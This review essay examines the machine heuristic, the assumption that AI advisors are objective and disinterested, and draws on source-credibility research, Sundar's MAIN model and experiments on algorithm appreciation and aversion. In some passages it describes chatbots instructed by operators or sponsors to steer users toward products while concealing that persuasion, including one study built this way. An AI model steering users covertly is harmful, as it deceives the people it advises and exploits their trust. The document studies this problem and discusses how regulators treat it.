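# The machine heuristic and the perceived neutrality of AI advisors

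## What it means for an advisor to seem neutral

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that a source has qualities such as objectivity and accuracy because it is a machine. This shortcut matters more as people take advice from chatbots on purchases, health, money and politics, because people's trust in advice depends partly on where it seems to come from.

A shopper gets the same recommendation from a salesperson, a friend and a chatbot: the 900-dollar laptop is the best buy for her kind of work. The salesperson probably knows laptops well but may earn a commission. The friend gains nothing from the sale but knows little beyond the laptop she owns. To the shopper, the chatbot seems to combine the salesperson's knowledge with the friend's lack of a stake, so she has no obvious reason to discount its advice.

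### Competence and motive

The shopper is asking whether each source is knowledgeable and whether it has something to gain from the shopper. The distinction is very old. A textbook chapter, *The Dimensions of Credibility*, credits Aristotle with the idea that credibility has two independent dimensions. One is knowledge, defined broadly enough that an eyewitness to a car crash counts as an expert on that crash. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that also reviews the research on people, describes separate bodies of work on how people track an informant's accuracy and how they watch for an informant's incentives.

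In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, the psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) defined expertise as the perceived correlation between a source's reports and the truth. They defined bias as whatever people think pushes those reports above or below the truth on average. Their example is a used-car salesman who can tell a good car from a bad one but prices every car too high because he profits when buyers overrate his stock.

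A listener can handle these faults in different ways. She can give an ignorant source less weight. She can correct a knowledgeable source that leans, and then use what it told her. Birnbaum and Stegner write this as a weighted average. Leaving out the buyer's initial impression, it comes to

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂(s₂ + b)) / (w₁ + w₂)

where R is the buyer's judgment of the car's value, s₁ is the standard "blue book" price, s₂ is the source's estimate, w₁ and w₂ are the weights on each, and b is the correction for the source's lean. Say the book price is $500 and an expert mechanic, who happens to be a friend of the seller, estimates $700. A buyer who weights the two equally and ignores the friendship arrives at $600. If she takes $100 off the mechanic's figure on account of the friendship, she arrives at $550. Halve the weight on the mechanic, because he is only an amateur, and the same correction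 moves her by $33 instead of $50. So in this model an overlooked motive costs the buyer more when the source seems to know more, which is an uncomfortable property if the source is a chatbot that seems to know everything.

An advisor's motives may also be a bigger worry than its competence. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out that other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, so it is usually reasonable to rely on their competence. But their interests rarely match ours exactly, and sometimes misleading us serves them best. Sperber and colleagues propose that humans therefore have a set of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, directed at the risk of being misinformed. If they are right, we lose our main reason for checking what a source tells us when it seems to have no interests.

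Perceived neutrality here means a user's belief that a source has no slant and no interest in what the user concludes, whether or not that is true. People also trust advisors they believe are on their side, as when a shopper trusts a friend's advice at dinner because the friend is partial to the shopper. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, described both kinds of trust in a 2023 blog post about chatbots. They wrote that people may trust machine answers too much because machines "may seem neutral or impartial", and that people may also come to feel that a chatbot understands them and is on their side. Much of the trust that people place in assistants may be of this second kind.

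### Three things that "biased" can mean

People use "biased" to mean systematic error, an interest in the outcome or partisan slant. A source errs systematically when its reports miss the truth in a consistent direction. It has an interest in the outcome when it, or whoever is behind it, gains if the listener reaches a particular conclusion. It has a partisan slant when its output favours one side of a political or social dispute. These often occur together, which is why people use one word for all three, but each can occur alone.

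A thermometer that always reads two degrees high has a systematic error but no other kind of bias, since it has no stake in the temperature and no political allegiance. By Birnbaum and Stegner's definitions it is even an excellent expert, because its readings rise and fall exactly with the temperature, and anyone who knows about the error can subtract two degrees. Many people have something like this thermometer in mind when they call machines objective. They mean that a machine can be wrong but has no motive to deceive. Whether this is true of a chatbot is a separate question.

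Suppose a manufacturer pays an engineer to testify that a cable is safe, and the cable is safe. She has an interest in the outcome, but she is right. The fee is a good reason for the court to check her reasoning, but it isn't evidence that her conclusion is false. A juror who rejects her testimony because of the fee ends up with a less accurate belief than a juror who never heard about it. Because suspicion can lead people to reject true claims, those who are less suspicious of machines will not always be worse off.

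An advisor can be biased and still honest. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) argues that some earlier researchers conflated bias with untrustworthiness. A lifelong party member can sincerely report a skewed view of the other party's candidate, and she may have no financial interest in persuading anyone.

The hardest case is a chatbot with an undisclosed sponsor. A laptop maker, for example, pays the company that runs the chatbot, and the company instructs the software to favour that maker's laptops. The advice then serves a commercial interest, even though it has no partisan slant and may contain no error, since the sponsored laptop may really be the best buy. The chatbot itself perhaps wants nothing from the shopper in any ordinary sense, but the sponsor and the operator have a motive, and it affects the advice through the software's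 instructions. A shopper can therefore reasonably believe that software has no wants and still be wrong to conclude that its advice is disinterested. When a salesperson earns a commission, the shop setting at least hints at a motive, but the chatbot's shopper has no such cue. According to the FTC staff post, people should know if an AI product is steering them to a particular seller or product because of a commercial relationship.

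The same ambiguity now troubles regulators. In July 2026 the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed to apply the law on deceptive practices to companies that market AI systems. According to the law firm Covington, in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency distinguishes motive from error: deliberate steering towards undisclosed objectives may be deceptive, while "hallucinations" are false statements that chatbots produce because of technical limits. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) adds an example of partisan slant, in which a company promises neutrality while directing its chatbot towards liberal views. The National Consumer Law Center, a US group that advocates for low-income consumers, objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create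 Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats any attempt to remove discrimination from an AI system as "ideological bias", whereas the Center regards it as correcting a systematic error.

Telling an honest mistake from a deliberate one is even harder in a real case. PYMNTS reports in *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* that the agency has no test for this, partly because AI systems already give different answers to the same question. An ordinary user who sees only one answer has less evidence than the FTC.

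### The claim in four steps

The claim examined here is that people do not view an assistant presented as a helper with the suspicion they have learned to apply to advertisers and advocates. The claim has four parts, and evidence could disprove any of them.

1. A machine label suggests objectivity. The shopper sees "AI assistant" and takes the answer to rest on facts and not on opinion. This fails if people who read identical text rate it no more objective when the label names an AI than when it names a person.

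2. Objectivity suggests the absence of a motive. Having judged the assistant objective, the shopper does not suspect persuasive intent, the aim of changing her choice in a direction fixed in advance. If people call an AI source objective and still attribute as much persuasive intent to it as to a human source, the inference does not happen.

3. Without a perceived motive, learned resistance stays inactive. People discount messages and produce objections to them (counterarguing) once they recognise a persuasion attempt, drawing on what they know about persuaders, which researchers call persuasion knowledge. There are two ways to refute this. People might resist an assistant just as much when they see no motive in it. Or experimenters might reveal the motive and find that resistance does not rise, in which case ignorance of the motive was not what had kept it down.

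4. Users who never notice persuasion never learn to resist it. A buyer who regrets a purchase can blame the salesperson and be warier next time, but a user who never suspects the assistant has nobody to blame. Evidence that users grow warier of an assistant's motives over months of use, without anyone having exposed the steering to them, would count against this. A comparison of heavy and light users at a single moment would not settle it, because trusting people may simply use assistants more.

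*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) formalises the link between motive and resistance. It models a speaker who chooses what to say partly to inform and partly to push the listener towards a conclusion, with a parameter β for the strength of the push. At β = 0, the speaker only informs. A listener who suspects that β is above zero discounts what she hears, and weak evidence can even backfire. If a salesperson's best point about a laptop is its attractive colour, the shopper may conclude that it has few other merits, since a keen seller would have led with something stronger. The same remark from a source at β = 0 would count slightly in the laptop's favour. In these terms, the claim is that people assume β is zero for an AI assistant when the true value may be higher.

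People probably remain somewhat vigilant toward an assistant that seems neutral, so they are likely to counterargue less but not stop entirely. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to the way people walking through a crowd monitor those around them, usually without noticing, and pay closer attention when the situation requires it. They also question the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when circumstances demand it, because someone with no vigilance could not recognise such circumstances.

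The argument also depends on four uncertain steps. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. Even if one is false, people might still lower their guard with assistants for other reasons. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that a chatbot's cooperative, non-confrontational tone may reduce vigilance, which could happen whether or not people think machines are objective. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes "deferred trust", in which people who distrust the humans available to them turn to AI, which only has to seem more competent or neutral than those humans.

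### How source-label experiments work

Most of the evidence on the early steps comes from one design. Experimenters show every participant the same message and vary only the source label, which states who or what produced it. They assign the labels at random, so with enough participants the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. Any difference in their ratings beyond what chance would produce must then come from the label. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic early experiment on source credibility.

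An "AI" label may make a source seem both more knowledgeable and less self-interested, so if the labelled message is more persuasive, the experimenter cannot tell which belief caused the effect. Birnbaum and Stegner avoided a similar problem by varying expertise and bias separately. They described the person who inspected a car as low, medium or high in mechanical expertise, and as a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or an independent.

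Experiments with chatbots can similarly vary what participants are told. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compares a control group with one group that learns it is dealing with an AI and another that learns of the chatbot's persuasive purpose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) has a chatbot promote sponsored products. In one condition the products are openly labelled, and in another the chatbot is instructed to conceal the persuasion. Live conversations are closer to real use, but participants don't all read the same wording, because a chatbot's replies depend on what each person types.

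### Reading the results

Suppose participants rate a message's objectivity from 0 to 100, and the average is 62 under an AI label and 57 under a human one. Whether five points is a lot depends on how much individual ratings vary, so Cohen's d divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, which measures that variation. With a standard deviation of 20, d is 5/20, or 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen person from the AI-label group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the human-label group about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label had no effect.

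A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured the difference. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. In the invented example, 400 people in each group give an interval from 2.2 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero. With 50 in each group, it runs from −2.8 to 12.8, which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

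That matters for the refutations listed above, most of which depend on showing that the label makes no difference. A small study whose interval includes zero does not show this. A study with 2,000 people in each group and a difference of 0.3 points would have an interval from about −0.9 to 1.5. Readers could reasonably conclude from it that any effect of the label, at least on that message and those participants, is too small to support the argument.

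## The machine heuristic and how it is triggered

The idea of a machine heuristic comes from *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a book chapter about how young people decide what to believe online. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Pennsylvania State University, started from the difficulty of identifying the source of online information. A friend might email a news story that he found in a newsgroup, where someone had copied it from a newspaper's website, which had taken it from a wire service. Few readers will check all four sources. Sundar argued that they rely instead on quick impressions, many of which come from the technology rather than the content.

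### The MAIN model

Sundar sorted the features of digital media that create such impressions into four classes, whose initials give the model its name. Modality is the form of the content, such as text, sound or video. People may trust a video because it resembles real life, or dismiss a flashy one as a gimmick. Agency is who or what appears to be the source: an editor, a computer, a crowd of other users, or the reader. Interactivity covers what users can do and how the system responds. A box asking for their preferences, for example, suggests that the results will suit them. Navigability covers links, menus and rankings. Many people assume the first search result is the most important.

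Sundar classes the machine heuristic under agency and describes it as the rule that if a machine chose a news story, it must have chosen objectively and without ideological bias. His evidence was an experiment he had run with Clifford Nass, a pioneer of research on how people respond to computers. Participants read identical online news stories, which the experimenters said had been chosen by news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. They rated the stories as better when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had.

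This result is weak evidence for a rule about objectivity. Participants rated the quality of the stories, and Sundar later proposed the machine heuristic as the probable reason for their ratings. Participants also preferred other users to the computer as selectors, so a low opinion of news editors would produce much the same result.

According to the chapter, a cue is anything on or around the screen that can trigger a heuristic, which is a rule of judgment that the person already holds in memory. The person then uses that rule to judge the content. For the laptop shopper, the cue is the label "AI assistant" and the heuristic is her belief that machines rely on facts. She may judge the recommendation to be objective before weighing any of the reasons for it.

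This happens only if she notices the cue, the rule comes readily to mind, and it fits the task. She might overlook the label, or she might never have thought of machines as objective. Or she might be asking which laptop looks nicest, where objectivity seems irrelevant.

Sundar allows that people can apply a heuristic deliberately while examining the content closely. More often, he suggests, they apply it without being aware of it and can say only that the message feels credible. Researchers therefore can't simply ask people whether they used the machine heuristic, and have to infer it from patterns in what people do.

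### The airline-booking experiment

The best-known attempt to find such a pattern is Sundar and Kim's *Machine Heuristic* (2019). The researchers asked 160 people recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, which was human for some participants and a machine for others. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for credit card details, and participants reported how willing they were to provide them. Sundar and Kim also measured belief in the machine heuristic with five statements about interacting with machines.

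People were more willing to give their card details to the machine than to the human, but the difference depended on how strongly they already believed in the machine heuristic. Strong believers were more willing than weak believers to disclose to the machine, while the two groups did not differ in their willingness to disclose to the human. In Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, Sundar explains that for people who did not hold the belief, it made no difference whether the agent was a machine or a person.

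The model predicts this if a cue calls up an existing belief rather than creating one. A person who has never thought of machines as safer than people has no such belief for the machine agent to call up. The human agent serves as a check, because if the believers had simply been trusting of people, or careless with their cards, they should have been more willing to give their details to the human too.

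Sundar and Kim could assign the agents at random, but they could only measure participants' beliefs about machines. People who trust machines may differ in other ways. For example, they may have booked more flights through automated systems without trouble, and that experience might have made them willing to share their card number. Participants also only said what they intended to do, which is easier than handing over a real card number.

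A bigger problem with applying the result to advice is that the belief was about security. Someone could believe that a machine won't gossip or copy down a card number for its own use and still suspect the agent of pushing an expensive fare. In the Penn State account, Sundar warned that the people who build and run machines could exploit this trust to extract personal information. He also suggested that honest designers could increase trust by making clear that no human is involved. Either group could use the same cue, and he thought a subtle one would be enough for people who strongly trust machines.

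In *Online Privacy Heuristics that Predict Information Disclosure*, Sundar, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 786 people in a national survey what they would disclose in common online situations. They proposed that each cue on a screen triggers its own heuristic, which gives people a separate reason to disclose. On that view, the machine heuristic is one shortcut among many, and a chat window could easily trigger several of them.

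In at least one experiment, prior belief had the opposite effect. In *Are You Aware of What You Are Watching?*, Oh and Park (2022) built an imitation of YouTube and showed 89 South Koreans the same list of 14 videos. One group heard a synthetic voice say that an algorithm was preparing their list, while the other heard a human voice credit a video specialist. Half of the videos broke YouTube's content guidelines, including hate speech and instructions for 3D-printing guns.

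The machine group rated the recommendations more highly, 4.18 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale. The difference of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 1.1, so the true difference could be large or negligible. But within the machine group, people with more trust in machines liked the recommendations less. Oh and Park suggest that these people had expected the algorithm to predict their tastes and were disappointed by the list, which the researchers had fixed in advance. If that is right, believing in machines also leads people to hold them to a higher standard, at least where people can judge the output for themselves, as they can with a video. The effect may not extend to advice on buying a laptop, because a shopper may never find out that another one would have been better.

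### Measuring the belief

A poor measure may also partly explain the contrary finding. Oh and Park used three statements: that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions don't harm others. A person could easily agree with the first and reject the second. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.56, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

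In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) set out to build a better scale for measuring the machine heuristic. They first asked 270 people open-ended questions, then wrote possible items based on the answers and their own analysis of the concept. They gave these items to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of items that people tended to answer alike. They then surveyed another 411 people to test whether the same structure appeared. The result was a seven-item scale, along with six groups of words that people use for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

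Yang and Sundar treat the six groups as "formative" indicators, meaning that they jointly make up the concept but need not vary together. For example, a person can think of machines as expert and rigid without having a view on whether they are fair.

Of these terms on Yang and Sundar's scale, only "fair" plainly concerns neutrality. "Expert" and "efficient" describe competence, while "rigid" could describe either, since a system that can't adapt to an unusual case presumably can't bend the rules for a favoured seller. Yang and Sundar say the heuristic grew out of a long-standing assumption that machines perform better than people. A high score on their scale therefore doesn't establish that someone thinks machines have no motives.

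The same difficulty affects studies of chatbots. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* measures the machine heuristic with seven adapted items, one of which is "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs." A person might agree because she finds AI impartial, or because she finds it patient or well informed. Such a score doesn't separate the first two steps of the claim, objectivity and the absence of a motive, from each other or from competence.

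People who believe strongly in machines may also judge human sources more favourably. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found that believers rated factual claims as less biased and more credible, but that naming an AI or a human journalist as the source made no difference overall. A difference between the two sources appeared only among strong believers, as in the airline experiment, and only in an unplanned analysis.

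### Positive and negative versions

Many people also hold unflattering beliefs about machines. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. They studied content moderation, or deciding which posts a website should remove. An automated moderator might fit both beliefs, finding every post that contains a slur but failing to tell an insult from a victim's account of being insulted.

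Molina and Sundar found that trust in other people, fear of AI, political ideology and "power usage" (roughly, how skilled and heavy a user of technology someone is) all helped predict which version a person applies. People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines, which fits the "deferred trust" described earlier.

The task also affects whether people favour a machine's advice. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* reviews research in which people were more likely to consider AI recommenders more competent than human ones when a purchase was practical than when it was for pleasure. People also preferred a human for subjective or moral questions, reasoning that machines have no mind or emotions. The laptop shopper might therefore trust a chatbot's advice about processor speed but ignore its advice about colour.

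Both versions of the heuristic are beliefs about what machines can do, not about what their owners want, so the negative version is not a form of suspicion. A woman who thinks a chatbot is too crude to understand her marriage can still assume that it has no reason to mislead her, and may accept its summary of a politician's record without wondering who wrote its instructions. The negative version therefore probably gives little protection against a hidden sponsor. It may even make manipulation seem less likely, if people think manipulation takes a subtlety that machines lack.

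These beliefs are also fairly easy to change. *AI assessment changes human behavior* examines the assumption that an AI assessing people gives more weight to their analytical qualities than to their emotions and intuitions. In a pretest with 441 participants, the average strength of this assumption was 5.55 for an AI assessor and 4.90 for a human one. When the researchers had people do a short exercise, in which they thought about what they expected of the AI and then considered the opposite, the AI figure fell to 5.19, which removed more than half of the gap. The test concerned a different belief from neutrality, but it suggests that stored beliefs about machines can change.

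### Computers as social actors

An older line of research points to the opposite conclusion, that people treat computers much as they treat each other. As Lombard and Xu recount in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Nass and his colleagues proposed this in the 1990s as the "computers are social actors" paradigm. In their classic experiment, people worked with a computer and then answered questions about its performance. They gave kinder answers when the same computer asked the questions than when another computer across the room did, or when they answered on paper. They were polite to the computer even though they presumably knew it had no feelings.

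Nass and his colleagues thought that people respond socially to machines mindlessly. Words, a voice or turn-taking trigger habits learned with other people, which users apply without considering whether they make sense. Others think that some users sincerely attribute human qualities to machines, which researchers call mindful anthropomorphism. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes the evidence for the two explanations as mixed, and Lombard and Xu accept both as complementary.

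The social account and the machine heuristic lead to different expectations about persuasion. If people respond to a chatbot mainly as a machine, they should trust it for qualities no salesperson has. If they respond to it mainly as a social partner, they should treat a pushy chatbot with some of the suspicion they have for a pushy salesperson, and give a friendly one some of the credit they give friends.

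In 2008, Sundar suggested that human-like features, such as a voice or a personality, trigger a "social presence heuristic" and weaken the machine heuristic. He suggested that which heuristic adds more credibility depends on the content, so machine-like cues would help a news selector, while human-like cues would help with emotional matters. His example of the latter was Ramona, an early online chatbot with a human-like appearance, which was very successful at getting strangers to confide in it. He also proposed a "helper heuristic", which leads users who see an agent as a helper to trust it emotionally and tell it about themselves. The original model therefore included a kind of trust that doesn't depend on seeing the agent as objective, and this is at least as relevant to today's assistants as the machine heuristic.

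Gambino, Fox and Ratan, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that the social account needs expanding because both people and technologies have changed since the 1990s. Eun-Ju Lee, a media psychologist at Seoul National University, criticised both mindlessness and the machine heuristic as explanations of how people respond to machines in *Minding the source* (2024), and proposed a theory of human–machine communication that incorporates both perspectives.

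Some combination of this kind seems necessary, since a theory has to explain both politeness to a computer and a preference for a machine over a human travel agent. Attention could be part of the explanation. A person who has just read "AI assistant" is thinking about machines and may draw on her beliefs about them, but after twenty minutes of friendly conversation she may have returned to ordinary social habits. If so, people will use the machine heuristic more in an experiment that shows them one short message under an AI label than they do in long conversations.

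### Automation bias

Researchers often mention the machine heuristic together with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence or one's own judgment should lead one to reject it. Sundar and Kim list automation bias as a keyword, and Oh and Park use it to explain why people liked a machine's list that contained offensive videos. The two concepts are easy to confuse but need different evidence. The machine heuristic is a belief about a source, which a person can hold even if the advice is excellent or they ignore it. Automation bias is a pattern of behaviour, so to demonstrate it an experimenter must show that people follow the machine when it is wrong.

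*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* had participants classify images in a simulated medical diagnosis task, with recommendations from a fictitious AI that made noticeable errors. The study tested whether people would follow the bad advice, and found that they went on making the same errors without the AI.

A participant in a study of automation bias might follow the system because she thinks it is objective. But she might also be tired, unsure of herself or keen to finish, or she might assume that a hospital would not use a bad system. None of these other reasons involves a belief about motives. Such studies therefore show that people can rely too much on machines, but they can't show that people do so because machines seem neutral.

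### From news selectors to chatbots

Sundar's machine chose among stories that journalists had written, and the 2019 agent found a flight and took payment. In such cases, objectivity fairly clearly means applying the same procedure to everyone, without favouritism. A conversational language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes the content itself and can recommend, console and argue in the first person. By Sundar's reasoning, this human-like behaviour should weaken the machine heuristic.

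Some users still apply the machine heuristic to chatbots. *When the source is a bot* compared how people evaluated information from Google and from Bing-Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. A dozen participants relied on the heuristic with the chatbot, while the researchers saw no sign of it with Google. Participants trusted Google to rank good sources highly, but they still scrolled down and chose among the results. One participant said it had never occurred to her to look at the chatbot's sources. The researchers suggest that the difference may arise because the chatbot generates the content itself, a feature that seemed likely to weaken the heuristic but may instead strengthen it.

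The participants' explanations are less clear on neutrality, though. One said "This technology knows everything" and asked what he knew compared to it. Another thought she trusted the chatbot because it was a search engine made for such questions. The researchers classify these remarks as a belief that machines are more objective than people, but they seem to be about knowledge.

In *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, some participants described the AI as objective and unbiased. They did not explain why, although some connected it with the AI not being human. This is roughly what one would expect if people were applying a stored belief without examining it. Participants also attributed human-like qualities to the AI, such as different personalities. The two sets of beliefs seemed to coexist, contrary to the idea that one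 replaces the other.

The strongest evidence of carry-over comes from an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which randomly assigned 520 people to discuss a personal decision with a partner they believed was either an AI or a human. Those who believed their partner was an AI sent more "oracle" messages, in which they looked to the partner for the answer to a subjective personal question. This is surprising if people think machines are bad at subjective matters, as the negative heuristic implies. Within the AI group, people who saw AI as warmer also sent more of these messages. This is only a correlation, but it again suggests that human-like and machine-like qualities can add up.

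An AI label can also make people rate advice lower. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read identical advice written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that it came from ChatGPT and others that another online worker had written it. Those told it came from ChatGPT rated it as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. These ratings don't show whether participants thought ChatGPT was more impartial than the online worker, because someone can find advice generic and still think it impartial.

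Beliefs about machines change as the machines do. *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, which reports two small experiments, concludes that people's ideas of what AI can do are less fixed than researchers once suggested, and that people are open to AI in roles they used to reserve for humans, such as telling jokes. Someone who answered questions about "machines" in 2019 may have pictured a booking system, while today she may picture a chatbot she talks to every evening. People probably now see machines as less rigid and more expert. It is harder to guess whether they also see them as less fair, since machines that can hold a conversation are the first that could plausibly have opinions.

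## Algorithm appreciation and the weight given to machine advice

People can say that machines are objective and still ignore a machine's advice, so psychologists who study advice-taking look at what people do after receiving it. They mostly ask questions with numerical answers, so that they can measure how far people move their estimates towards the advice. In some experiments, people move further when they think the advice came from an algorithm, which is called algorithm appreciation. In others, they prefer human judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. Much of the research since 2015 is about when each occurs.

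### Weight on advice

In the usual experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. Weight on advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the participant moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 180 pounds, and her advisor's estimate is 163, which is 17 pounds lower. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.45, she lowers her guess by 7.65 pounds, to about 172. At a weight of 0.30, she lowers it by 5.1 pounds, to about 175. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advisor's estimate.

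The measure becomes unreliable when the first guess is already close to the advice. Someone who starts at 164, one pound from the advice, scores either 0 or 1 if she answers in whole pounds. People sometimes overshoot the advice, which researchers usually reset to a score of 1, or move away from it, which they usually reset to 0.

If one randomly chosen person advises you, and they are as likely to be right as you are, you should generally average your estimate with theirs, a weight of 0.5 on the advice, because your errors will partly cancel out. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice. A low weight on a machine's advice therefore isn't evidence of aversion to machines, since people give too little weight to advice from nearly everyone.

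### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues showed 202 people a photograph of a man, asked them to guess his weight, and then gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds. They told one group that this was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment, and the other that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. The advice was also nearly exact, as the man weighed 164 pounds.

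The average weight on advice was 0.45 in the algorithm group and 0.30 in the other. The difference of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.25, and Cohen's d is 0.42, which is fairly large for a change of a few words. For the woman whose estimate started at 180 pounds, the difference comes to about two and a half pounds. People in the algorithm group also became more confident that they were within 10 pounds of the truth, by almost 9 points out of 100, compared with 4.5 points in the other group.

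The researchers then tried tasks that seemed less suited to a machine. They asked 215 people to forecast where ten songs would rank on the Billboard "Hot 100" chart. On average, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and other people's advice a weight of 0.21. Another 286 participants read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike. They predicted how attractive and funny that person would find someone in a photograph, and how much the two would enjoy dinner together. Even here, people gave more weight to the algorithm (0.38) than to other people (0.26).

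Other researchers did not expect this. Logg and colleagues showed the dating materials to 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment and decision making, and offered them a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people actually gave the algorithm's advice about 0.12 more weight.

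Participants may have inferred more from the labels than who the advisor was. In the song task, one group read that 275 other participants had made the forecast, while the other read only that "an algorithm" had. Someone in the second group could have imagined a program with access to streaming figures, and giving such a program more weight would have been sensible. This is less of a problem for the photograph task, since both groups knew that the number came from past participants' guesses, and the difference between the groups was about as large. Still, the phrase "an algorithm ran calculations" suggests something cleverer than averaging.

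The human advisors were also ordinary people like the participants. Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer human experts to ordinary people, perhaps more strongly than they prefer algorithms to ordinary people. The laptop shopper is often choosing between a chatbot and a salesperson who knows a lot about laptops, and we can't tell from these experiments which she would follow.

People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and that the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. The researchers put the right weights at 1 and 0.5, so participants underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

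### Rivals and experts

People's preference for algorithms weakens when the alternative is their own opinion. Logg and colleagues told 403 people that they would estimate where a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any information about the state, participants chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. Eighty-eight percent chose a statistical model's estimate over another participant's, and 66 percent chose the model's over their own.

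Participants' confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups, but they were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore ordinary overconfidence, which would lead people to discount advice from any source. A shopper who has already settled on a laptop may resist a chatbot's suggestion for this reason, without distrusting the chatbot.

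Expertise had a stronger effect. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the photograph and three forecasting questions: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

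The two groups differed in more than expertise, so the comparison is a loose one.

### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

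Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out. Others watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third group did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students. People who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it, which was a costly mistake because the model was more accurate than they were. Its practice forecasts were off by 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts.

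Across the five experiments, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. Even they were generally less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, so their reluctance is hard to explain by a failure to realise that the model was better. The same thing happened when the forecasts were about airline passengers, where human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the human forecaster was another participant, so overconfidence can't fully explain it.

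In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged a little over 3 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen its forecasts, and about 2.5 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors hardly affected people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Very high expectations may explain part of the drop. In the largest airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It ranked 6 correctly. Participants who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15. Oh and Park suspected a similar disappointment in their video experiment, where the machine's list was least popular with the people who had the most trust in machines.

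People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see errors. Many people cite Dietvorst and colleagues as having shown a general dislike of algorithms, contrary to Logg's findings, but the two sets of experiments measured responses at different points. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task but left out the feedback. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, as one would expect from Logg's results.

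Seeing a machine make a mistake doesn't always lead people to discount its advice. Logg and colleagues mention older research in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from a computerised "expert system", and kept doing so after seeing the system make a mistake.

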